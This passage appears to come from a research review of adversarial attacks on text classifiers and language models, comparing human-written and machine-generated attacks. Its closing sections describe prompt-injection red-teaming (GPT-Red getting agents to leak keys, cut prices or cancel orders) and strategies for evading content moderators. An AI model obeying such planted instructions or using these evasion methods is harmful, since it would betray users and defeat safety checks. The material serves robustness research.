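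The researchers used a separate collection of paraphrases to test whether humans or ChatGPT produce better training data for classifiers. Crowdworkers in the 2020 study had also reworded a small sample of requests from each of five existing datasets, and the researchers had ChatGPT reword the same samples. They trained classifiers on each set of paraphrases and tested them on the remaining requests in those datasets. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases did better on three datasets and about equally well on two. The largest gain was on a set of flight queries, where accuracy was 87.6 per cent, compared with 79.5 for the human paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen the test datasets during its own training, which could have helped.

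The quality of the paraphrases depended heavily on the model. Falcon-40B, one of the leading open models at the time, sometimes answered the request instead of rewording it. After the researchers removed duplicates and invalid output, about half of its paraphrases remained with the basic instructions, and 28 per cent remained when they also told it to avoid certain words.

A human paraphrase cost about five cents, roughly 600 times as much as one from ChatGPT. That ratio excludes the cost of having a person read them all. If each check took five seconds and the checker earned $10 an hour, checking would cost 1.4 cents per paraphrase, about 170 times as much as generating it. If both kinds of paraphrase were checked this way, a human one would cost less than five times as much as a generated one. Once generation is almost free, a cheaper model saves very little, so any further savings have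 to come from checking.

ChatGPT also never made the game players' favourite edit, which was to replace a name with another name for the same thing. It kept "NY" as "NY" in every paraphrase, while crowdworkers readily varied such names. Cegin and colleagues thought better instructions might fix this. If so, the list of seven strategies could still be useful in a prompt, without any reinforcement learning. The result comes from a 2023 model that was simply asked to rephrase, and current models may well vary names without being told to.

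In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) tested three crowdsourcing techniques in prompts for five language models. Banning overused words, which had made crowdworkers' paraphrases more varied, did not increase variety by a statistically significant amount. Using unusual earlier paraphrases as the starting point for new ones brought no consistent benefit. Showing the model unusual earlier paraphrases as examples worked better. It significantly improved the accuracy of one type of classifier in 14 of 30 comparisons, but rarely made a significant difference for the other type. This is a reason to try putting recorded attacks in an attack generator's prompt before writing elaborate rules, although the examples in this study came from the models themselves and were not written to fool a classifier.

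The method of choosing such examples seems to matter less. In *Use Random Selection for Now*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) found that more sophisticated methods seldom did better than random selection, and only slightly better when they did.

Even for ordinary paraphrases, cheaper methods sometimes worked about as well as language models. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared language models with older programs that insert or swap words or translate a sentence into another language and back. Producing 15 new versions of each of 100 examples per category cost about $5 with a language model and about 30 cents with a word-insertion program. The language model was worth the extra cost only with five to 20 original examples per category. With 30 or more, the two methods usually produced about equally good classifiers.

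The researchers treat the sixteenfold difference in price as important, but $4.70 would pay for less than half an hour of a checker's time at $10 an hour. For attacks, the number of original examples matters more than the price difference. At 13 minutes of play per success, 20 human attacks would take a little over four hours to collect, and 100 would take more than 21. Language models helped most when originals were scarce, and human attacks are likely to stay scarce because they take so long to collect.

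## What other studies of human attacks found

Seventeen players editing 41 tweets provide little data for building a generator. Other researchers have looked for patterns in edited film reviews, inference problems, contest questions and misspelt web comments.

### People and programs on the same reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) hired 43 people on Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews until a RoBERTa model misjudged whether each review was positive or negative. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve meaning and grammar. They saw the model's prediction after each round of changes, and the page coloured the words that most affected the prediction.

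Four programs, also limited to replacing words, attacked the same 170 reviews. TextFooler swaps influential words for synonyms, and BAE gets its replacements from a language model. Genetic and SememePSO search through many combinations of substitutions. A separate group of people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third.

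| Attacker | Fooled the model | Successes that kept their sentiment | Fooled the model and kept sentiment | Mean queries per valid success | Reviews with more grammatical errors than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
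| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

People produced the smallest share of valid attacks. The rules about meaning and grammar made the job much harder, since the same workers had fooled the model 86 per cent of the time in a practice task without those rules. Researchers with experience in language processing also tried the full task and did worse than the crowdworkers.

The sentiment check was lenient, however. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". This reversed the phrase's meaning, but readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible. A check of each altered sentence would have rejected that edit, so the programs' validity rates are probably too high, and the human rate may be too.

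Changes in naturalness did not differ significantly between people's attacks and those of any of the four programs. On a five-point scale, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 for people's valid, successful attacks and by 0.67 for TextFooler's, and changed by 0.20 or less for the other three programs'. However, only about 48 human attacks were valid, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

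People's clearest advantage was that they used fewer queries, or requests to the model for a prediction. Their average of 10.9 excludes the queries needed to colour the words. Colouring a 200-word review takes about 200 queries, because the software hides a different word each time. Adding even one such pass would bring the human total close to BAE's.

Queries to a small model are also very cheap compared with labour. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews, partly because they had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes to each one. At $12.40 per worker, each attack that fooled the model and kept the review's sentiment cost about $11, not counting the raters' pay. Needing few queries did not make these attacks cheap, though it is valuable if the target system limits or charges for attempts.

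### Which words people replaced

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed the same edits to find out how people had managed with so few queries. They kept only the attacks that preserved the review's sentiment, including those that failed to fool the model.

People and programs differed most clearly in how common their replacement words were. Programs tend to replace a common word with a rare one, such as "annoying" with "galling". People's replacements were typically a little over half as common in the model's training data as the original words, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as common. The standardised effect size for this drop in frequency was 0.2 for people, which is small, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the programs.

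People also chose replacements closer in meaning to the original words than every program except Genetic did. But their replacements were further from the original words in successful attacks (an average distance of 0.52 on a standard measure) than in failed ones (0.44). Fooling the model seems to have required some change in meaning, which may help explain why so many of the original human successes failed the sentiment check.

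Other tendencies were weaker:

- **Emotional words.** About 23 per cent of the words people replaced appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words, compared with 17 to 22 per cent for the programs.
- **Order.** People barely favoured influential words when deciding what to replace first. The correlation between a word's influence and its place in the order was only −0.05.
- **Influence and success.** Attacks on more influential words succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.26. That accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in success.
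- **Position.** People preferred to edit the beginning and end of a review, although edits there did not affect the model's confidence noticeably more than edits in the middle.

The first few rounds of edits had the largest effect on the model's confidence, and the effect dropped sharply after about the sixth.

Mozes and colleagues think the results on influential words support targeting those words in automatic attacks. This evidence is weak, because the page had pointed the words out to people, and TextFooler and BAE already target influential words. A programmer could still take some useful settings from the study, such as preferring common replacements and moving on after six rounds. None of the tendencies explains how people found good replacements so quickly. Mozes and colleagues also warn that 170 attacks may be too few to train a program on.

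### Forty tags for inference problems

People who write new text, rather than editing single words in film reviews, can draw on anything they know. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) classified the reasoning needed for all 3,200 development examples from *Adversarial NLI*. In one example, the passage describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*. The writer claimed that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019 if the title means both films, but the model labeled the claim a contradiction. The example's tags cover ages, outside facts and wordplay.

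One expert spent several hundred hours applying the 40 tags. A second expert tagged 200 examples in about 20 hours, or six minutes each. At that speed, tagging all 3,200 examples would take 320 hours and cost $9,600 at $30 an hour.

The two experts often disagreed. They used an average of 5.6 and 6.5 tags per example, of which only 2.8 were the same. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

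κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the coders agree about a tag, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For one rare tag they agreed 99 per cent of the time, but kappa was almost zero because nearly all the agreement came from examples where neither coder used the tag. Average kappa was 0.34 for the broad categories and 0.29 for the detailed tags. Williams and colleagues call this fair agreement, although anything below 0.40 is poor on the scale in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025).

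They also report raw agreement of 92 per cent for the broad categories and 75 per cent for the detailed tags, but these two figures may have been swapped. If each coder applies a broad category to a third of the examples, 92 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.82, far above the published 0.34, while 75 per cent gives 0.44, which is much closer.

The broad categories can still show whether the attacks changed between rounds. Williams and colleagues expected writers to abandon a trick once the model had trained on it. The share of examples involving numbers fell from 40.8 per cent in the first round to 38.5 in the second and 20.3 in the third. The first drop could be chance. The second probably reflects the new kinds of passage in the third round, since numbers mattered in 39.7 per cent of the Wikipedia examples but only 3.5 per cent of those based on fiction. The figures are therefore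 poor evidence that retraining removed the pattern.

They are also a poor guide to which tricks work best, because these development examples are all confirmed model errors. Without tags for the failed attempts, a common tag may only mean that writers often tried that kind of question.

### A list made before the attacks

Kovatchev and colleagues, who won the 2022 question-answering contest, started by listing linguistic and reasoning problems that they expected to be hard for the model, then tried each on a small sample. They recorded how often each type of problem fooled the model and how often a passage allowed a question of that type. Under the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), teams could practise as much as they liked against the model they would face in the contest.

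The model handled most of the list well, and only a few types of question fooled it consistently more than half the time. The team used seven types in the contest:

- **Distractors** steer the model towards a wrong answer of the right kind. One passage described narrow dust belts with sharp boundaries and wide belts with radii over 50 astronomical units. Asked about a belt of 80 to 90 units with sharp boundaries, the model answered "narrow belts".
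- **Numerical reasoning** requires a calculation or comparison.
- **Temporal reasoning** requires working out what was true at a particular time.
- **Garden-path questions** seem to ask one thing until the last few words change their meaning.
- **Coreference** depends on what a word such as "their" refers to.
- **List questions** ask for a whole list or for certain members of it. Asked for nine composers, the model named three.
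- **Common-sense questions** rely on everyday knowledge or on extending an idea, such as working out what the "C" in an invented aircraft name would mean.

The team's 62 per cent error rate covers all seven types together. The paper doesn't give a rate for each type, but it describes how widely some of them apply. Distractors suit many passages. Questions about time were very successful but relatively rare, because they need a passage with several dates and events. Garden-path questions suit more passages, but the model often answered them correctly.

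A generator's designer needs both figures, because a question type's expected number of wins per passage is the share of passages that allow it multiplied by its success rate. Suppose time questions fit 10 per cent of passages and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while distractors fit 60 per cent and succeed 50 per cent of the time. Time questions would then produce 8 wins per 100 passages and distractors would produce 30, even though each distractor is more likely to fail.

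### Misspellings collected from the web

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, avoided both paid writers and hand coding. From more than 18 million sentences, many of them abusive comments, they extracted over 600,000 ways in which people had altered the spelling of words. They then built an attack called ANTHRO, which works as follows:

1. The program gives every word a code based on its sound. The older system it builds on, Soundex, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The new version also treats lookalike characters, such as "0" and "o", as the same and can keep more of the opening letters.
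2. It groups words that share a code. For example, "dirty" and "dirrrty" both go under DI630.
3. To attack a text, it finds the word that most affects the classifier and looks up spellings within a set number of character changes. The researchers allowed one change, which rules out "dirrrty".
4. It keeps the spelling that reduces the classifier's confidence most, and repeats the process with other words until the label changes or it runs out of words.

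The researchers compared ANTHRO with TextBugger, which invents misspellings by rule. They used both to generate altered versions of offensive words, then searched for those versions in 34 million online news comments. The comments contained 55.7 per cent of ANTHRO's versions and 7.1 per cent of TextBugger's.

ANTHRO's realistic misspellings did not always fool classifiers more often than TextBugger's. Averaged over three tests of abusive-language detection, ANTHRO succeeded 75 per cent of the time against BERT, compared with 83 per cent for TextBugger, and 85 per cent of the time against RoBERTa, compared with 79 per cent. The paper's summary gives success rates of about 83 and 91 per cent, but these are for a version that chooses between both programs' misspellings, tested against classifiers with added spelling and character correction.

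ANTHRO's main advantage was that its output stayed readable. Annotators compared pairs of texts, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, that had fooled BERT. They significantly more often chose ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. TextBugger sometimes turned a word into a different one, such as "dumb" into "dub".

Defenders can also collect misspellings and train models on them. When Le and colleagues trained BERT on examples from a separate set of comments, ANTHRO's average success rate fell from 75 to 35 per cent. Newer models may need less of this training. In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) found generative language models fairly robust to common errors, although *perturber* (2026) cites growing evidence that typing errors and rewording still change models' answers.

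According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the four main benchmarks that use misspellings as attacks all generate them with TextBugger instead of using misspellings that people actually wrote.

### Labour, reliability and programming

These methods produce very different material for a programmer. The table also includes the hand coding behind the seven strategies from the false-information game.

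| Method | Labour after collecting the text | Reliability | Use in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding of game edits | Reading and grouping 1,905 edits | Unknown | Simple rules for some strategies; a paraphraser for others |
| Statistics on film-review edits | Little | Repeatable, but most tendencies are weak | Settings for an existing attack |
| Expert tagging of inference problems | Several hundred hours | Kappa of 0.34 and 0.29 | Difficult, because a tag names a kind of reasoning |
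| Mining of web misspellings | No coding of individual examples | Repeatable, but looser matching lets in wrong words | Direct, because the program looks up replacements |

Mining is the easiest method to automate, but it works only if people leave suitable examples in public and a program can recognise them. A program can match "republikan" to "republican" by sound, but it has no comparable way to recognise a question that relies on common sense. The people who wrote the misspellings may not have been trying to fool a classifier, so each spelling is only a candidate attack until someone tests it. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a database of human-written alterations, and its definition of them does not require that they fool a model.

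Expert tagging covers much more of what people do, but coders who disagree about a tag would probably also disagree about whether a generated example fits it. The contest team's approach seems a better starting point for a generator, because a planned list defines each question type before anyone writes an example, and a pilot can measure how often each type works. The list can miss attacks that nobody thought of in advance, so some free play against the model is still worth paying for.

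### Patterns that recur

A few broad patterns appear in several tasks. One is the use of numbers and dates, which appear in *Adversarial NLI*, in the contest, and in the game as changes of units. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that Japanese quiz questions requiring numerical answers were harder for language models than for people.

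Questions about what a word refers to are another example. The contest team used them, and Williams and colleagues found that problems involving references were the hardest category for the models they tested. Common sense also recurs. In each round of *Adversarial NLI*, 58 to 64 per cent of the examples needed reasoning beyond the text. In 2024, Sung and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 still struggled with common sense and multi-step reasoning in their new question set.

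Some of this overlap may arise because the researchers used many of the same linguistic categories. The source texts also matter, since people tend to write questions about dates when a passage is full of them.

Other patterns depend on how a particular model reads text. In tests by Le and colleagues, an automatic attack called VIPER, which adds accents to letters, fooled RoBERTa almost every time but fooled BERT only about 7 per cent of the time on average, because the version of BERT they tested strips accents. That version also ignores capital letters, so "democRATs" could fool only RoBERTa. The composer question worked because the model had to copy its answer from one stretch of text, which most current chatbots don't have to do.

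The patterns that recur most widely are therefore the hardest to program as rules. Questions that need common sense may work against many models, but a person or a capable language model has to write them. Adding an accent takes one line of code, though the attack stops working when the model changes.

### Language models as coders

Language models might also take over some of the coding. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models generally agreed well with human coders when there were few categories. With 10 to 30 categories, the results varied widely, and trained people also struggled with complex schemes. The 40 tags for *Adversarial NLI* would be hard for either to apply.

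In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), six open language models and three people devised their own labels for sentences. Expert raters generally preferred the models' labels for easy sentences and the people's labels for difficult ones. Attacks are often written to be hard to interpret, so people may label them better than models do.

A model may also miss the patterns a researcher most wants to find. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) used a language model to extract attack types from research papers, and an expert checked 13 of the papers. All 76 of the model's extractions were genuine, but it missed nine other attacks, all lesser known. Some of the papers described these in as much detail as the famous attacks it extracted from the same paragraph. A new human tactic would be even less known, so a model might overlook it more often.

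None of these three studies gave a model a record of human attacks on another model. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer, although people still did the coding. It collected 5,002 posts that had passed moderation on Chinese platforms and that users later reported. A language model screened the posts for deliberate evasion. Two experts then independently recorded each post's original meaning and how its author had disguised it, and a third checked their work. At one minute per post for each expert, the three would need about 250 hours in total.

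A clustering program sorted the posts into 229 groups. Another language model then wrote new evasions using a strategy for each group, which it revised over 12 rounds. On average, 80.3 per cent of the rewrites got past seven leading language models acting as moderators and, according to a language model judge, kept a recognisable harmful meaning. When people checked a sample of rewrites that had got past the moderators, they agreed with 83.8 per cent of the judge's decisions that the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The main comparison did not include an attacker that started without the human strategies, so it is unclear how much of the success came from those strategies and how much from the 12 rounds of feedback.

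## Generators trained on human attacks

Experts had to work out how the author of each post in *EvoHarmBench* had disguised its meaning before a program could copy the posts. Designers can skip that step by training a language model on the attacks, in the hope that it learns the patterns.

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried this on the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, using the 16,946 training examples that people had written against a BERT model. They retrained BERT on these examples and on imitations generated by T5, another language model. They then tested it on the second and third rounds, which people had written later against stronger models and which T5 never saw. T5 was about as good at inference as the BERT model it was meant to help, so any gain was unlikely to come from the generator being better at the task.

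Sinha and colleagues describe every seed as one that fooled the model, but the training data include failed attempts. The published error rates imply about 3,500 confirmed errors in the whole round. The development and test sets contain 2,000 of these, so only about 1,500 of the 16,946 seeds can be confirmed errors. This affects the break-even calculation because an attempt costs far less than a usable example.

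### Two ways to imitate an attack

Each seed has a passage, a claim that a person wrote about it, and a label (entailment, neutral or contradiction). In direct imitation, the researchers gave T5 the passage and the label and trained it to reproduce the claim. The training loss for a claim of K words is:

−Σ log p(wₖ | passage, label, w₁ … wₖ₋₁), summed from k = 1 to K

The loss is high when T5 gives a low probability to the next word of the human claim. After training, T5 wrote up to 100 new claims for each passage, and each claim kept the label T5 had received as input. This procedure does not ensure that a new claim fits its label.

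The second method adds a small classifier to steer the writing towards the right label:

1. The researchers train T5 on the seeds to do two jobs: write a claim from a passage, and predict the label of a passage and claim together.
2. They freeze T5 and train a one-layer classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. T5 starts a new claim for one of the seed passages, writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software calculates a loss, L = L(label) + λL(copy). The first part is high when the small classifier gives the desired label a low probability. The second is high when the text departs from the original human claim.
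4. The software adjusts T5's weights in ten steps to reduce L, and T5 produces the next token.
5. When the claim is complete, the software restores T5's earlier weights and moves to the next seed.

The researchers set λ to 0 for inference problems, so only the label counted, and to −1.5 for hate speech, which pushed the new text away from the original.

The small classifier got only 71 per cent of ordinary inference problems right, compared with 91 per cent for T5, and attacks are harder. To work around this, the researchers steered the generator with the same seeds they had used to train the classifier. As a result, the output mostly recombines old material. For example, one seed contained the claim that Nassau County's population had grown between 2010 and 2016, and another contained a reference to the Crystal Mountain Resort. The generator produced "Crystal Mountain population increased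 from 2010 to 2016."

### Accuracy on later attacks

The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on the human first-round attacks and then on generated data. BERT-Attack, like TextFooler, swaps words in the seeds. CT-GAN trains a generator and a classifier against each other. The two "ordinary data" rows use the same methods as the last two, but the generator learned from the ordinary datasets SNLI and MultiNLI.

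| Generated data added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Steered imitation of ordinary data | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
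| Steered imitation of attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitating human attacks raised BERT's accuracy by almost 11 points on each later round, to 43.4 per cent on the second with steering and to 40.2 per cent on the third without it. This took BERT from slightly below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing to somewhat above it. None of the other generators took it clearly above that rate on either later round.

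It is less clear whether steering is worth the extra effort. It beats direct imitation by four points on the second round, with a standard error of nearly three points, and has no lead on the third. The training schedules also differed, since BERT trained on human and generated attacks mixed together with steering, while with direct imitation it trained on the generated ones last. A steered run also took about 100 GPU hours.

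A comparison with another round of human attacks is more useful to a buyer, and the paper's appendix has the figures. Adding the 45,460 human training examples from the second round, with no generated data, gave 41.6 per cent on the second round and 38.4 per cent on the third. Steered imitation of the first round alone gave 43.4 and 39.9 per cent. At the roughly $1 per example that Kiela and colleagues quoted for *Adversarial NLI*, the second human round would cost about $45,000, while a hundred GPU hours at an assumed $2 each would cost $200.

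With human attacks from both rounds and generated imitations of both, steering reached 48.1 per cent on the second round and 42.8 per cent on the third. For a team that already had the generator, the extra human data still added about three points on attacks from a round it had not yet seen. That is a poor return on $45,000 unless the team also needs new attacks for testing.

The retrained model got worse at ordinary problems:

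| Training | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 90% | 86% |
| Then human attacks | 82% | 77% |
| Then direct imitations as well | 74% | 69% |
| Human attacks and steered imitations | 75% | 66% |

Steering gained 10.9 points on second-round attacks but lost 7 points on SNLI and 11 on MultiNLI, compared with training on human attacks alone. If those figures carried over to a real system, attacks would have to make up 39 to 50 per cent of its input before steering improved its overall accuracy. The loss may be avoidable, because the last stages of training used no ordinary examples, and Kaushik and colleagues found that adding ordinary questions back removed most of a similar loss.

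The results on hate speech were weaker. They were measured by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With about 8,000 seeds from the second round of a hate-speech collection, direct imitation raised AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered it by 0.01 on the next two rounds. Steering raised AUC by 0.02 on both later rounds, about the size of the standard errors (0.024 and 0.018). These results do not establish that imitation helped against later attacks.

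### Measures that failed to pick the best generator

A team choosing between generators would like to judge their output without retraining a model each time. The usual measures are the share of examples with correct labels, the share that fool the model, and similarity to real attacks. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three generators by hand:

| Generator | Correct labels | Correctly labelled examples that fooled BERT | Effect on round 2 accuracy |
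|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | −4.6 points |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | +6.6 points |
| Steered imitation | 78% | 88% | +10.9 points |

The BERT model in the third column had already been trained on the first-round human attacks. TextFooler beat direct imitation on both measures, and its output also resembled the second-round attacks more closely, but training on that output harmed the model.

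Surprisingly, data with 61 per cent wrong labels still helped, possibly because the mistakes were spread fairly evenly. If they were split equally between the two wrong choices, each would get 30.5 per cent of the labels. The right answer, with 39 per cent, would still be the most common, and a model could learn it from hundreds of thousands of examples. TextFooler's mistakes may have been more systematic. In the published samples, it changed a film director's name from Singh to Seng but kept the label "entailment", even though the claim no longer followed from the passage. Many examples like this would teach a model to ignore changes of name.

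Something else may have gone wrong with the TextFooler run. The model trained on its output scored 13 per cent on SNLI and 7 per cent on MultiNLI. Random label errors would push a model towards the guessing rate of 33 per cent, not far below it. Swapped label codes could produce such scores, and if they did, the TextFooler result is poor evidence about word-swapping. BERT-Attack and CT-GAN also failed to help, so the case for imitation doesn't depend on the TextFooler result.

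The paper also reports that none of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy. The published p-values imply that the researchers had only three datasets for label errors, four for attack success and seven for similarity. With three datasets, a correlation has to exceed 0.99 to be significant. The p-value for attack success on the first round looks like a misprint. With four datasets, p equals one minus the size of the correlation, which matches the published values for the second and third rounds. The first-round correlation was −0.98, so p should be 0.02, not the published 0.20. That would make the correlation significant, meaning that datasets with more successful attacks tended to give lower accuracy on that round.

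The counterexample therefore shows that a generator with better labels or a higher success rate is not always more useful. Labels may still matter, since the generator with the most accurate labels did best on the second round.

An earlier experiment had a similar result for attack success. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) trained a small version of GPT-2 on human-written attacks, using the words that had most influenced a classifier's decision as the prompt. They then generated new attacks by giving it those words with the opposite label. For hate speech, annotators judged 73 per cent of the best version's output natural, compared with 53 per cent of TextFooler's. The target classifier misclassified only 21 per cent of that output, compared with 69 per cent of TextFooler's. But retraining the classifier on 150 NaturalAdversaries examples raised its F1 score on HateCheck,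 a separate test, by 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for 150 TextFooler examples. Both gains are small, and neither method made any difference on inference problems.

### How many seeds a generator needs

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks used to train the direct-imitation generator:

| Seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated data | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
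| 100 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| 2,048 | 43.2% | 33.2% | 36.5% |
| 4,096 | 43.3% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| 8,192 | 44.5% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| All 16,946 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

With 100 seeds, the generated data did not improve accuracy on the later rounds and lowered it by 11 points on the first. With 500, accuracy fell slightly on the second round and rose on the third, but only to about the guessing rate. With 1,024 or more, accuracy improved on both later rounds. Accuracy on the first round stayed below the baseline until the generator had 8,192 seeds.

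The jump in the table's scores with all 16,946 seeds probably comes from generating more examples, not from the extra seeds. Sinha and colleagues say that every row used 10,000 generated examples, but in their appendix, 10,000 examples from a generator with all the seeds gave only 41.8, 32.3 and 36.3 per cent. The scores in the bottom row match the result for 850,000 examples. If the other rows did use 10,000, there is no sign that seeds beyond the first thousand or so helped. A team with 1,000 seeds might do better to generate more examples from them than to buy more seeds.

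Accuracy on all three rounds rose as the number of generated examples increased to 850,000, about 50 per seed, but fell at 1.6 million. The researchers call this inconclusive because, in the largest runs, BERT usually reached its best accuracy after seeing only about 30 per cent of the examples.

The experiment limited only the generator's seeds to 1,000 human attacks. The BERT model had already trained on all 16,946 human examples in every row, so the results don't show that 1,000 attacks are enough for the whole process. A team with only 1,000 would start with a weaker model, and nobody measured how much the imitations would help it.

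### Facing new attackers

The study's largest gap, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, is that no one attacked the improved model. The second- and third-round attacks had already been written to exploit the weaknesses of other models. A person attacking the retrained BERT would see which old tricks no longer worked and try something else. Accuracy on a stored test can't measure how hard the model would be to fool once attackers adapted.

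An earlier study of question answering, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021), did hire new attackers. Bartolo and colleagues started from the 30,000 training questions of *Beat the AI* and built a pipeline that selects a passage, picks out possible answers, generates a question for each answer, and then filters or relabels the result.

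In the last stage, six question-answering models answer each generated question. Suppose the pipeline picks "1940" from the invented lighthouse passage as the answer and generates the question "When did the keeper's daughter leave?" The right answer is 1968. If all six models answer 1968, the pipeline can correct the label without a person. If they disagree, it can drop the question. This is cheap, but it has a weakness when used for adversarial data. The pipeline is likely to drop questions that confuse all six models, and if they all make the same mistake, it uses that mistake as the label.

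The pipeline produced about 315,000 questions. Bartolo and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model first on these and then on the ordinary and adversarial questions written by humans. Its F1 score on the *Beat the AI* test questions was 3.7 points above the previous best, and it improved on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets. Performance on ordinary data therefore mostly rose, whereas it had fallen for Sinha and colleagues. The reason may be the filtering or the final training on human data that included ordinary questions, but neither study tested this directly.

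In the human test, the researchers assigned writers at random to different models and had other people validate their wins:

| Target model's training | Validated model error rate | Attempts per usable example |
|---|---|---|
| Human questions only | 17.6% | 5.7 |
| Human questions and the synthetic set | 8.8% | 11.4 |
| Human questions and a larger synthetic set | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The synthetic questions halved the error rate against people who could change tactics, which is much stronger evidence than a gain on stored attacks. As in the study of inference problems, more generated data was not always better, and the larger set gave only about 60 per cent of the benefit.

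The test compared training with and without synthetic questions. It did not include a model trained on the same number of questions from a generator trained only on ordinary data, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having more training data. The test also covered only one cycle, and a second would take twice as many attempts to get each usable seed.

Generators that imitate human attacks may also fail to find new kinds of attack. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) tested whether generators could fool a safety classifier with a type of attack unrelated to any already known. The best existing methods did so only 5 per cent of the time.

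### Attackers trained by playing against a model

Several systems from 2026 do not start from a collection of human attacks. The largest is an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that collections of existing attacks, including human ones, are too small, and that models quickly learn their patterns but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

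Their solution is self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train together. In each game, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent send a secret key to an outside address, and one place where it may plant text. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and an automatic check rejects attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden instruction, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

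In principle, this removes the need to buy new seeds after every round. It worked less well with one defender, because the attacker settled on a narrow range of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the human contestants when it had one attempt and could not query the target. GPT-Red did far better than the contestants. It also got an AI agent running an office vending machine to cut prices to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

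OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4 per cent, and the contestants' original attacks stopped working entirely. The second result has the same weakness as the tests on *Adversarial NLI*, since the contestants had written their attacks for earlier models. Few organisations could afford to set up this method, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

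*IH-Challenge* (2026), a smaller project, is a set of training tasks in which a model must follow a higher-ranking instruction, such as a developer's, when a lower-ranking one conflicts with it. The researchers hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after training on these tasks, with a bounty, usually $510, on each combination of model and task type. Against the original model, people made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36 per cent of tasks, with a success rate of 1.5 per cent per attempt. They made more attempts against the retrained model but succeeded less.

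Other recent work aims to make attackers less specialised. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on prompts written by a language model. The attacker improved even at pursuing harmful goals that were not in its training.

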